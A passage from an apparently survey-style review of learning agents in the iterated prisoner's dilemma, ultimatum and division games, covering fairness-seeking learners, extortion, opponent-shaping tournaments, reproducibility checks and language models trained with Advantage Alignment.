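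ω = e^(−(V₁ − V₂)²/(2σ²))

where σ sets how much inequality the agent tolerates. At σ = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 gives a 61% chance of judging by the total, and a gap of 0.3 only about 1%.

If this agent and a selfish learner both start by always defecting, the agent begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total payoff, which lowers its own payoff. The resulting gap between their payoffs makes the agent focus on fairness, so it shifts toward cooperating only when its partner does. Once the agent reciprocates enough, the selfish learner earns more by cooperating, and the total rises without opening a new gap.

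McAvoy and colleagues used the same four payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues. Only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation, but most pairs did when one member was a fair learner of this type. The fair learner needs both of its aims, because an agent that aimed only for a high total payoff ended up cooperating with a partner who defected, and one that aimed only for equality got equal but low payoffs.

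McAvoy and colleagues tested whether such a rule could survive by modelling a population in which learning rules spread according to the payoffs they bring. The result depends on how many learning steps the players take before their payoffs are compared.

| Learning steps | What evolution favours |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Selfish learning |
| About 20 to 60 | Whichever rule is already common enough |
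| More than about 60 | Fair learning |

Fair learners lose out in the early steps, when they cooperate with partners who don't yet cooperate, and benefit only later. A selfish learner never earns less than its fair partner. Yet selfish learners die out in the long run, because survival depends on average earnings and two selfish learners usually earn very little when paired with each other.

The advantage disappears in games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total, even if they divide it unequally, because evolution in this model responds only to a rule's average payoff. The same would presumably apply to the ultimatum game if players were equally likely to have either role. Two naive learners already collect nearly the whole $10, so a rule that divided it equally would have no higher average. Fair learners in the model also competed only with selfish ones, never with a more capable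 agent that plans over many updates, as M-FOS does.

Zero-determinant strategies can also produce equal payoffs. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to enforce V_X = V_Y, the linear relation with χ = 1. After playing 100 random opponents in succession, the agent had learned a strategy much like tit-for-tat. Any partner that raises its own payoff against this strategy raises the agent's by about the same amount, so a selfish partner has an incentive to cooperate. The learner that cares only about equality gets stuck in defection because it tries to match just one partner's payoff, and mutual defection achieves that. This agent avoids the problem because it has to match the payoff of any partner, which requires it to return cooperation as well as defection.

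### Fairness when one side takes most of the gains

A partner who always cooperates with the χ = 3 extortioner gets 1.91 per round, while the extortioner gets 3.73. The table compares this outcome with mutual cooperation and mutual defection on the four measures used earlier.

| Outcome | Total | Worse-off player | Nash product | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
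| Successful extortion | 5.64 | 1.91 | 2.48 | 0.84 |
| Mutual defection | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Extortion is worse than mutual cooperation on every measure and better than mutual defection on all but the equality index. The extortioner takes three quarters of the gains from cooperation, but the equality index of 0.84 understates this inequality because it also counts the 1 point that each player could get without any cooperation.

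Extortion in effect turns the IPD into an ultimatum game. The extortioner offers a quarter of the gains, and the partner can accept by cooperating or refuse by defecting. Refusing lowers the partner's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extortioner's by 2.73. In the inequity-aversion model that Hughes and colleagues used, the partner refuses if α, its dislike of having less, is above 1/2. The threshold for refusing $2 of $10 in the ultimatum game was 1/3.

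People often refuse to give in to extortion. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what it was. When the program used the χ = 3 strategy, the students cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds and 33.3% of the last three. Among students who faced a "generous" program, which bore most of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, cooperation rose from 31.3% to 85.4%. Both programs rewarded additional cooperation equally, so a desire for money can't explain the difference.

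The refusals seem to depend on subjects believing that their opponent is a person. When experimenters told subjects they were playing a computer, the difference disappeared. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports similar results from sufficiently long games in which subjects knew their opponent was a computer. They eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up averaging more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

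Naive learners don't resist in this way, because they accept any terms that leave them better off than defection. When Meulemans and colleagues put both kinds of agent in the same group, the learning-aware agents shared the gains with each other but kept extorting the naive learners. Cooperation between learning-aware agents therefore depends on each being able to put pressure on the other.

Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes how changing what the stronger agent maximises can protect weaker partners. When the researchers rewarded M-FOS for the average payoff of both players instead of its own, it led every type of partner they tested to full mutual cooperation. With its original reward, M-FOS scored higher than it would have under mutual cooperation against all of them except another M-FOS agent.

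## What happens when different learning methods meet

Most evidence that learning agents cooperate comes from self-play. In practice, an agent would also meet agents that use other learning methods, and a strategy that cooperates with a copy of itself may do badly against them.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a round-robin tournament against two kinds of Q-learner and two methods that gradually shift probability towards the better action. Each pairing lasted 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average payoff in the IPD and finished near the middle in matching pennies. But none of its rivals was designed to shape an opponent, so the tournament didn't show what happens when two different shaping methods play each other.

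The same paper suggests why a self-interested owner would adopt LOLA. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised a player's average payoff whichever of the two methods the other player used. In the paper's IPD, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. Against a naive learner, a player averaged −1.99 with naive learning and −1.28 with LOLA. Against a LOLA agent, the averages were −1.54 and −1.04.

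Closely related opponent-shaping methods can also cooperate with each other. When Hutter paired LOLA with Stable Opponent Shaping in his one-round prisoner's dilemma, the results were much the same as for two LOLA agents.

### A tournament with nine entrants

Lee and colleagues ran a much harder test, in which most of the entrants were shapers. Each pairing in the IPD played 128 separate "lifetimes" of 50 matches, with 20 rounds per match. Agents could change their policies between matches. A method's score was its average payoff per round against its eight opponents, weighted equally and excluding self-play. Mutual cooperation had a payoff of 3 and mutual defection a payoff of 1.

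The entrants had very different information about their opponents, as the table shows. The last column gives each entrant's payoff against the naive learner, followed by the naive learner's payoff.

| Entrant | Information used during play | Mean score | Against the naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Moves in past matches, own payoffs | 2.18 | 3.96, 0.90 |
| LOLA with opponent modelling | Moves, both players' payoff tables | 1.96 | 2.90, 2.60 |
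| SHAPER | Its own history of play | 1.94 | 3.53, 1.57 |
| M-FOS | The opponent's last policy | 1.91 | 3.88, 1.08 |
| POLA with opponent modelling | Moves, both players' payoff tables | 1.79 | 3.75, 1.26 |
| M-FOS, history version | Moves in the last match | 1.73 | 3.13, 1.83 |
| Reciprocator | The opponent's policy and payoffs, practice matches | 1.64 | 1.08, 1.93 |
| Naive learner | The opponent's last policy | 1.64 | – |
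| Learning-aware agent | Its own history of play | 1.54 | 2.02, 1.93 |

SHAPER is a simplified relative of M-FOS, and Reciprocator is an agent that gets an extra reward for returning good and bad treatment. The learning-aware agent is a reconstruction of Meulemans and colleagues' method. No pair of different methods reached mutual cooperation. LOLA and the naive learner earned the highest joint payoff, 5.50 out of a possible 6.

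### The rule that came first

Lee and colleagues introduced DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping). They trained a small neural network to act as the update rule instead of deriving one by hand. After each match, the network takes as input a few statistics for each of the five situations in a memory-one policy, including how often the situation arose, how often the opponent then cooperated, and what the agent earned. It then raises or lowers the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation. The network stays fixed during the tournament, while the policy it adjusts starts out random in every lifetime.

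The researchers trained the network over lifetimes of 100 matches, adding random noise to its changes and reinforcing those that led to higher payoffs later. At first, 40% of the training weight went to self-play, 40% to naive learners, and 20% to opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later training added fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and exploiters built to beat the current rule. In the IPD, the later training made no clear difference to the score, which was 2.16 before it and 2.18 after.

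When DUOS played the naive learner, both began by cooperating in about half of all rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. To test whether DUOS's final policy alone could produce this result, Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with DUOS using that policy from the first match. The naive learner then ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS averaged a payoff of 1.42 per round instead of 3.96. DUOS's success therefore came from changing its policy as the naive learner adapted.

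In self-play training, the researchers credited each copy with the average payoff of the two, which matters for interpreting the 93.4% cooperation rate between two DUOS agents. In a symmetric game between two copies of one rule, a change to the rule that raises the average payoff also raises each copy's expected payoff, so this training doesn't make the rule altruistic. But the researchers did select the rule on the assumption that the opponent would use it too, which two independent learners can't assume about each other. Copies from separate training runs also cooperated, so the result doesn't require identical networks, although both copies had the same kind of training.

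### First place with two wins out of eight

DUOS earned more than its opponent in only two of its eight pairings, against the naive learner and Reciprocator. It lost the other six by between 0.02 and 0.27 per round. It still came first because its payoffs were high even when it lost. For example, DUOS earned 1.73 when it lost to M-FOS, which earned 2.00. M-FOS earned only 1.05 when it beat its own history version, which earned 1.04.

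DUOS got almost a quarter of its total from its win over the naive learner, but it still leads with 1.93 if we leave that opponent out, followed by LOLA with 1.83. The order below the top two depends a good deal on which other methods take part. Without the naive learner, Reciprocator rises from seventh place to level with SHAPER at 1.72, because its worst result was against that opponent.

The difference between earning more and beating others is clearest in chicken, where two drivers got 3 each if both swerved, a driver who swerved alone got 1 while the other got 4, and both got nothing if they crashed. In a version of the tournament without SHAPER, the DUOS rule trained on the IPD scored 1.81 and came first. A rule trained on chicken itself came only third but scored 2.11, so an owner who cares about payoff rather than rank should prefer it. It had learned to swerve when M-FOS went straight,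 which raised its own payoff against M-FOS from 0.11 to 0.98. M-FOS gained even more, and its overall score rose from 1.60 to 2.31.

The stag hunt gave the opposite result to the IPD. Players scored 4 each for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare alone, and 0 for hunting stag alone. DUOS beat all six opponents but finished fifth of seven, because a player can outscore its partner in this game only by giving up the best joint outcome.

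### Shapers against other shapers

LOLA, POLA, both versions of M-FOS, SHAPER and the learning-aware agent played 15 pairings among themselves. Each averaged less than 2 in every pairing. The table shows some of these pairings, and two with DUOS for comparison.

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| POLA and M-FOS, history version | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| LOLA and POLA | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 | 1.35 |
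| LOLA and SHAPER | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| LOLA and DUOS | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 | 2.93 |

LOLA and POLA assume that the opponent is a naive learner, and the other four agents had trained only against naive learners. All six had learned to pressure a partner that gives way, but their new partners also applied pressure.

This makes the near-defection weaker evidence against shaping in general. M-FOS averaged 2.99 in self-play when its training schedule gradually replaced naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Lee and colleagues didn't enter that version in the tournament, so we don't yet know how it would play against LOLA or SHAPER.

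Meulemans and colleagues expected that one of their learning-aware agents would extort LOLA if it trained against many fresh LOLA agents, but considered the contest unfair to LOLA and didn't run it. In the tournament, the reconstructed agent beat LOLA by only 1.46 to 1.37. That doesn't refute the prediction, because the agent had trained against naive learners rather than LOLA agents.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SHAPER, reports a similar gap between self-play and play against a different method. It used a larger version of the IPD in which agents walk around a grid and collect tokens that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. All the shapers had trained only against naive learners. Two SHAPER agents averaged 16.5 points per episode, and two M-FOS agents averaged 16.3. When SHAPER played M-FOS,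 they got 7.3 and 5.1, close to the 5.6 that two naive learners earned. An agent's high score in self-play can therefore depend on conventions it shares only with copies of itself.

But SHAPER did better when paired with a third method that has no memory of earlier episodes. The two agents averaged 28.6 and 20.2, even though two copies of the memoryless method scored 0 together.

An earlier tournament had much more favourable results. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduced Reciprocator and tested it against naive learners, LOLA, M-FOS and one other method. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much the other agent's actions have helped or harmed it, minus what it has done in return. It receives an extra reward for actions that help an agent with a positive balance or harm one with a negative balance.

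In that tournament, mutual cooperation gave each player −1, and every pair that included a Reciprocator came close to that score. The Reciprocator averaged −1.03 with a naive learner, which averaged −1.06. LOLA and M-FOS also cooperated with each other, averaging −1.02 each. But in the tournament of Lee and colleagues, the Reciprocator scored only 1.08 with the naive learner, barely more than it would have scored under mutual defection.

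The settings differed in several ways that could matter. Zhou and colleagues calculated payoffs exactly for this test, while Lee and colleagues used only 50 sampled matches. When Zhou and colleagues used sampled games, the Reciprocator's behaviour cycled. Once the naive learner cooperated predictably, its actions no longer changed the balance much, the extra reward faded, and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The naive learner then defected more, which restored the extra reward and then cooperation. A short tournament could measure such a pair mainly while cooperation is low.

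### Which results could be reproduced

Lee and colleagues designed both the tournament and the method that won it, so the ranking is informative only if they implemented the rival methods properly. Before entering most of these methods, they tried to reproduce a published result for each. They fixed each test and its pass mark in advance, with one exception. These were the main checks for the IPD.

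| Method | Result of the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.04 in self-play, against −1.06 in the original | Entered |
| POLA | Matched the original code almost exactly | Entered |
| M-FOS | About −0.48 against naive learners, against −0.51 in the original | Entered |
| SHAPER | 2.97, just short of a pass mark of 3.15 | Entered and flagged |
| Reciprocator | Passed in 8 of 8 runs with the released code, 0 of 8 with the published formula | Entered with the released code |
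| Learning-aware agent | Passed for shaping naive learners, failed for mixed groups | Entered in the version that passed |
| LOQA | Passed in 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings, 0 of 3 with those in its code | Excluded |
| Advantage Alignment | Passed in 0 of 6 runs | Excluded |

*LOQA* and *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) both report policies close to tit-for-tat in the IPD. A LOQA agent assumes that the other agent is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values, and tries to change those values through its own behaviour. Advantage Alignment also uses estimates of the other agent's values.

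The failure of Advantage Alignment is hard to interpret. Its creators released code for other games but not for the IPD, and they didn't print the payoffs. Lee and colleagues therefore rebuilt the method on top of LOQA's code and tried two sets of payoffs, with three runs each. All six runs failed, but one mistake in the rebuilt version could have caused every failure. LOQA's own settings had also failed on the same test, which is another reason to doubt the rebuilt version. A competent team couldn't recover the published policy from the available description, but this doesn't show that the original experiment was wrong, and it is weak evidence about the method's performance in other games. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) chose Advantage Alignment for training language models partly because of its results in more complex settings.

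The failure with LOQA is more troubling because its code was released, but three runs are very few. A method that works 70% of the time would still have about a 22% chance of succeeding at most once in three runs. The paper also gives inconsistent lengths for training, 4,500 iterations in one place and 7,000 in another. The difference could matter, because the paper reports that agents who cooperate for long enough become less willing to retaliate.

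The failed check on mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents has the widest consequences for theory, because cooperation in such groups is central to Meulemans and colleagues' account of how extortion turns into cooperation. Lee and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.5 for recovering this effect and got 0.035. The code for this method hasn't been released either, so the failure may come from the reconstruction. Weis and colleagues later obtained cooperation from mixed groups with a different kind of agent, but some of them had also worked on the Meulemans paper, so the effect still lacks independent confirmation.

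### How shaping scales to larger games

Even a method that cooperates reliably in the IPD may need too much computation for a larger game. M-FOS has to learn how an opponent changes over many updates, and each attempt requires a complete run of the opponent's learning. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces M-FOS's neural networks with tables and proves an upper limit on the number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy. The limit grows exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of combinations of situation and action in the game.

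They tested the result in matching pennies, where it implies that each extra step of remembered history multiplies the experience needed by 16. Their measurements for histories of two to four steps were consistent with this. They couldn't run any of the more complex games from the M-FOS paper because the tables needed too much memory. An upper limit for tables doesn't prove that neural networks need as much experience, but it means there is no guarantee they can learn with less.

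M-FOS uses one policy to follow the opponent's learning and another to play the game, while SHAPER does both with a single recurrent network whose memory lasts through all of an opponent's updates. How evenly SHAPER shares the payoff with a naive learner depends on the game. In the grid version of the IPD, SHAPER averaged 22.4 points and the naive learner 21.5, compared with 15.5 for M-FOS and 23.9 for its partner. Two naive learners earned only 5.6 each. In the ordinary IPD, where a player exploited in every round would average −3, SHAPER exploited the naive learner, averaging −0.1 while the naive learner averaged −2.8.

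LOQA avoids the heavy computation of simulating the other agent's updates. In the Coin Game on a 3×3 grid, it trained in two hours, compared with eight for POLA. The LOQA paper's standard for strong performance required agents to cooperate with each other and resist a permanent defector. All LOQA runs met this standard on grids up to 6×6, while no POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3×3. LOQA's speed depends on its assumption about how the other agent chooses actions, and according to the paper, LOQA can't shape opponents that choose differently.

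The Coin Game may also make shaping look easier than it is. Khan and colleagues found that the agents' positions often reveal what they have just done, so an agent without memory shaped its partner as well as SHAPER did. A trained agent can also collect the coins before a beginner reaches any, which stops the beginner from learning.

Zhou and colleagues avoid long simulations by adding their extra reward within each game. In the Coin Game, their agents, called Reciprocators, needed only a fraction of M-FOS's experience to reach mutually beneficial behaviour. However, a Reciprocator no longer maximises its own payoff alone, and its designer has to choose how much weight to give the extra reward.

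### Mixed pairs in the ultimatum game

Lee and colleagues ran their tournament on five games: the IPD, matching pennies, chicken, the stag hunt and the Coin Game. They did not include the ultimatum game, so the results don't show which methods would divide money fairly with a stranger.

We can calculate outcomes for the simplest mixed pairs in the binary version. Suppose one player uses LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 1 and the other is a naive learner. Both take steps of size 1, and all probabilities start at one half. The outcome after ten updates depends on which player uses LOLA.

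| Proposer | Responder | Fair offers | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | LOLA | 95% | $4.86 | $4.79 |
| LOLA | Naive | 12% | $6.93 | $2.17 |

A LOLA responder can therefore teach a naive proposer to share, but the fair offers in the first row may not last, because this responder also drifts back towards accepting unfair offers. A LOLA proposer facing a naive responder moves towards the unfair split slightly faster than a naive proposer would. Averaged over the two roles, the LOLA agent earns $5.86 per game at this stage and the naive learner $3.51.

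## Language-model agents in dilemmas and division games

The agents in the previous sections were small programs that had no information about a game until they played it. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, has already learned to predict huge amounts of text, including textbooks on the prisoner's dilemma and reports of ultimatum experiments, and its developers have usually trained it further as an assistant. Its first moves in a game come from this earlier training. It becomes a learner like the earlier agents only when someone trains it on the game's payoffs. The distinction matters because many language models cooperate when they first play the IPD and then learn to defect.

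### The prisoner's dilemma before any training

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple strategies. In the IPD, GPT-4 followed the grim trigger strategy, defecting for the rest of the game after a single defection by the other player. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. GPT-4 did worse in Bach or Stravinsky, where two players can do well by taking turns. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it could predict that its partner would alternate but didn't act on the prediction.

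Newer models rarely cooperate if there is only one round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Most began to cooperate when they learned that the other player was similar enough to them, but GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, then fell back to 0% above that.

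Cooperating with a similar player can make sense in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players make the same move with probability s, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player who cooperates can then expect 3s, and one who defects can expect s + 5(1 − s). The expected payoff is higher for a player who cooperates if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. This reasoning is invalid in standard game theory because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

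In the repeated game, cooperation varies widely between models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had copies of twelve open-weight models play each other for ten rounds. Ten of the models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in 7% or less. None fell within the 20% to 50% range typical of people, but a simple Roth–Erev learner cooperated in 42% of rounds. The table shows six of the models, with their average offers in a one-round ultimatum game.

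| Model | Cooperation in the IPD | Ultimatum offer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 60% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 73% | 20% |

Cooperation in the IPD was a poor predictor of generosity in the Ultimatum Game. Qwen3-4B never cooperated but offered half the money, while Qwen3-8B always cooperated but offered about a fifth.

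These cooperation rates also depend on the prompt. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama-3.1's by 40. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

### Both roles in the ultimatum game

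Seven of Bin Tareaf's twelve models offered between 47% and 51% of the money. Three offered about a fifth, and only one matched the human average of about 40%.

Bin Tareaf tested each model as a responder with nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, presenting each offer twenty times. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them. Gemma2-9B refused essentially all of them, although accepting would always have earned it points. The two models look identical in the table above, but two Qwen3-8B players would divide the full sum at about 78 to 22, while two Gemma2-9B players would end up with almost nothing.

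In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026), the prompt describes a $100 game and directly asks the responder for its threshold, the lowest amount it would accept. This takes one question instead of 180, but it can't show whether the responder has a consistent threshold.

Gemma-7B, an older model, behaved quite differently from Gemma2-9B. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found that it accepted almost any positive offer. As a proposer, it offered 46% to 48% on average when the prompt gave the players genders. They summarised its play with the inequity-aversion model from the earlier sections, where α is the dislike of having less and β the dislike of having more.

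| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| People | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The estimated β fits the offers, since a proposer with β above 1/2 prefers an equal split even if the responder would accept less. The estimated α fits less well, because a responder with α above 1/3 refuses $2 of $10, whereas Gemma-7B accepted almost anything. The estimate of α therefore probably overstates the model's resistance to unfair offers.

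Some human generosity in the ultimatum game is probably meant to avoid rejection, but at least one language model is generous even when the recipient cannot refuse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to divide money with such a recipient. It gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. They also identified patterns of activity inside the model that distinguished generous from selfish answers. Strengthening the generous pattern raised both the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the minimum it would accept, and strengthening the selfish pattern lowered both. In this model, generous offers and the rejection of low ones therefore seem to have a common source.

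Responders also react to cues unrelated to money. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that models come closer to maximising expected value when they reason before answering. Even so, Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, refused unfair offers more often when the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people do.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tested refusals in a setting closer to politics. One model, Qwen3-Next-80B, played the representatives of three groups. One representative chose a plan, and all three then voted. If any of them voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. The voters approved all 37 plans that benefited everyone. The other 83 plans would have made one group lose points, and that group's representative vetoed every one.

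These voters did what a self-interested responder should do, and the proposers caused most of the waste. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have picked one of them in half the games. The model did so in only 6 of 60. When the prompt also listed how many groups each plan would benefit, the figure rose to 31 of 60. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, majority voting passed 15 of 24 plans, all at one group's expense, while a unanimity rule passed only two, both of which benefited everyone.

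### Recalling an answer or working it out

Language models have read about these games and may repeat what they read when tested, so researchers often disguise the games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, calls the moves "blue" and "yellow". But the prompt still has to list the payoffs, and a model could recognise the dilemma from those.

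Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong is a stronger test. Bin Tareaf did this by giving the responder 40 points for refusing an offer, so refusing was better than accepting anything lower. Only R1-Distill, the one model with special training in reasoning, adjusted correctly. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, a cutoff close to the one people usually use in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even 10 points.

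Qwen3-32B's threshold appears to be memorised, while R1-Distill's appears to be calculated. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, which fits neither explanation because people don't do this and the payoffs didn't favour it. Memorisation is therefore a real problem for some models, but it can't explain all the results.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports a more positive result, that suitably calibrated models reproduce average human cooperation. It also registers predictions for games that people haven't yet played. If those predictions prove accurate, the models can't simply have memorised the results. But researchers calibrated the models to match people, so their choices reveal little about how an uncalibrated agent would play.

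### What ordinary training does

A language model's initial habits matter less once it learns from payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the IPD and two division games. They disguised the IPD by omitting its name and calling the moves A and B. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each game lasted ten rounds.

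The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning with two copies of a model. After a batch of games, the program calculates each move's advantage, which is the discounted payoff from that point on minus the average in comparable games. It then adjusts the model to make moves with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. This is naive learning with a language model in place of the five probabilities.

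The outcome was the same as for small naive learners, and the models' cooperative background at most delayed it. In the IPD, every model's average payoff began above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 and drifted down towards it. In the division games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before becoming greedy themselves, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play.

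### Division without the right to refuse

The two division games differ from the ultimatum game in several ways. Both players state their claims at the same time, and neither can refuse the result. If the claims add up to no more than the quantity available, each player gets what it claimed. Otherwise the program divides the items in proportion to the claims:

share = quantity × own claim / (sum of both claims)

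In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 apiece, and both can see all the values. At least one kind is worth different amounts to the two players, but the full set is worth the same to both.

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Before making their claims, each player sends one message, in which they can tell the truth or lie about their hand. Both hands and claims become public after the round.

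In the ultimatum game, a dollar is worth the same to both players, so an equal split wastes nothing. But splitting the coins equally in Trust-and-Split makes the players' combined payoff much lower than it could be, as the table shows for one round.

| Division of the coins | Winning hand's payoff | Losing hand's payoff | Total | Equality index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the winning hand | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
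| Five each | 50 | 5 | 55 | 0.59 |
| Equal payoffs | 9.1 | 9.1 | 18.2 | 1 |

Equalising payoffs within the round would destroy more than four fifths of the possible total. But each player can expect the winning hand equally often, so two players who always give the coins to the winner average 50 each. Fairness here means taking turns, and a player has to accept getting nothing in some rounds and trust the other to do the same later.

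Claiming everything is the dominant choice in each round, because a player never gets less that way than by claiming less. But if both players claim everything, they average 27.5, and both would do better if they both claimed less. The game is therefore a repeated prisoner's dilemma about division. A player who receives too little can't punish the other by refusing, as an ultimatum responder can, but it can claim more in the next round.

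In Piche and colleagues' experiments, the greedy agents in Split No-Comm made the highest possible claim for every item, even those worth less to them. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

### The Advantage Alignment update

LOLA could in principle correct this, but its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, and a language model has billions. Piche and colleagues instead used Advantage Alignment, which needs only the two agents' advantages. The method assumes that the other agent favours actions with higher expected payoffs.

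Ordinary training weights agent 1's move in round t by its advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces this weight with

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

A positive weight makes the move more likely in future, and a negative weight makes it less likely. The formula has four parts:

- **A₁(t)** measures how good the move was for agent 1, as in ordinary training.
- **A₂(t)** measures how good the same round was for agent 2.
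- **The sum in brackets** measures how well agent 1 has done recently, with the latest rounds counting most.
- **β** sets the strength of the added term. At β = 0, only ordinary training remains.

If agent 1 has been doing well, the bracket is positive, and training reinforces moves that help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, the bracket is negative, and training reinforces moves that hurt agent 2.

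For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose agent 1's advantages were 2 in the last round and 1 in the round before. The bracket is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.61. If the advantages were −2 and −1, it is −2.61. Suppose also that a helpful move takes one point from agent 1 and gives agent 2 three, and that a greedy move does the opposite.

| Recent rounds | Weight on the helpful move | Weight on the greedy move |
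|---|---|---|
| Good for agent 1 | −1 + 7.05 = 6.05 | 1 − 7.05 = −6.05 |
| Bad for agent 1 | −1 − 7.05 = −8.05 | 1 + 7.05 = 8.05 |
| Either, with β = 0 | −1 | 1 |

Ordinary training always favours the greedy move here. Advantage Alignment favours the helpful move after good rounds and the greedy one after bad rounds, as tit-for-tat does.

The strength β needs careful tuning. The agents learn to be greedy if it is too low. If it is too high, the added term can dominate, and agents can increase that term by making their own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

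Piche and colleagues made two further changes for language models. They compared each game only with others that had the same random hands or item values, so that luck wouldn't look like good play. They also had the agent play an older version of itself, instead of the current one, in half of all games.

### Cooperators, greedy agents and exploiters

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment in eight separate runs per game. In the IPD, the resulting agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators. Against a permanent defector, they lost the first round and then defected.

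The next table gives average payoffs per round in the division games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are language models, with cooperators trained on the sum of both players' payoffs and greedy players on their own payoff. The figure of 127.5 follows from the rules of the game.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
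| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Against greedy players, the Advantage Alignment agents earned only slightly less than they would have by being greedy themselves, whereas cooperators earned far less. When the Advantage Alignment agents played each other in Split No-Comm, they earned 86% of the highest possible total, but greedy players already earn 65%. In both division games, the agents made up a little over 60% of the difference between the totals for greedy play and full cooperation.

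These averages include both successful and failed runs. In each division game, two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned exactly the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, close to the payoffs for full cooperation.

The agents also exploited partners who never retaliated, though less than greedy players did. Each agent met only partners from the run with the same number, so in the Advantage Alignment pairs it played a copy of itself. The table therefore doesn't show whether agents from separate runs would cooperate, which has been a weak point of other shaping methods.

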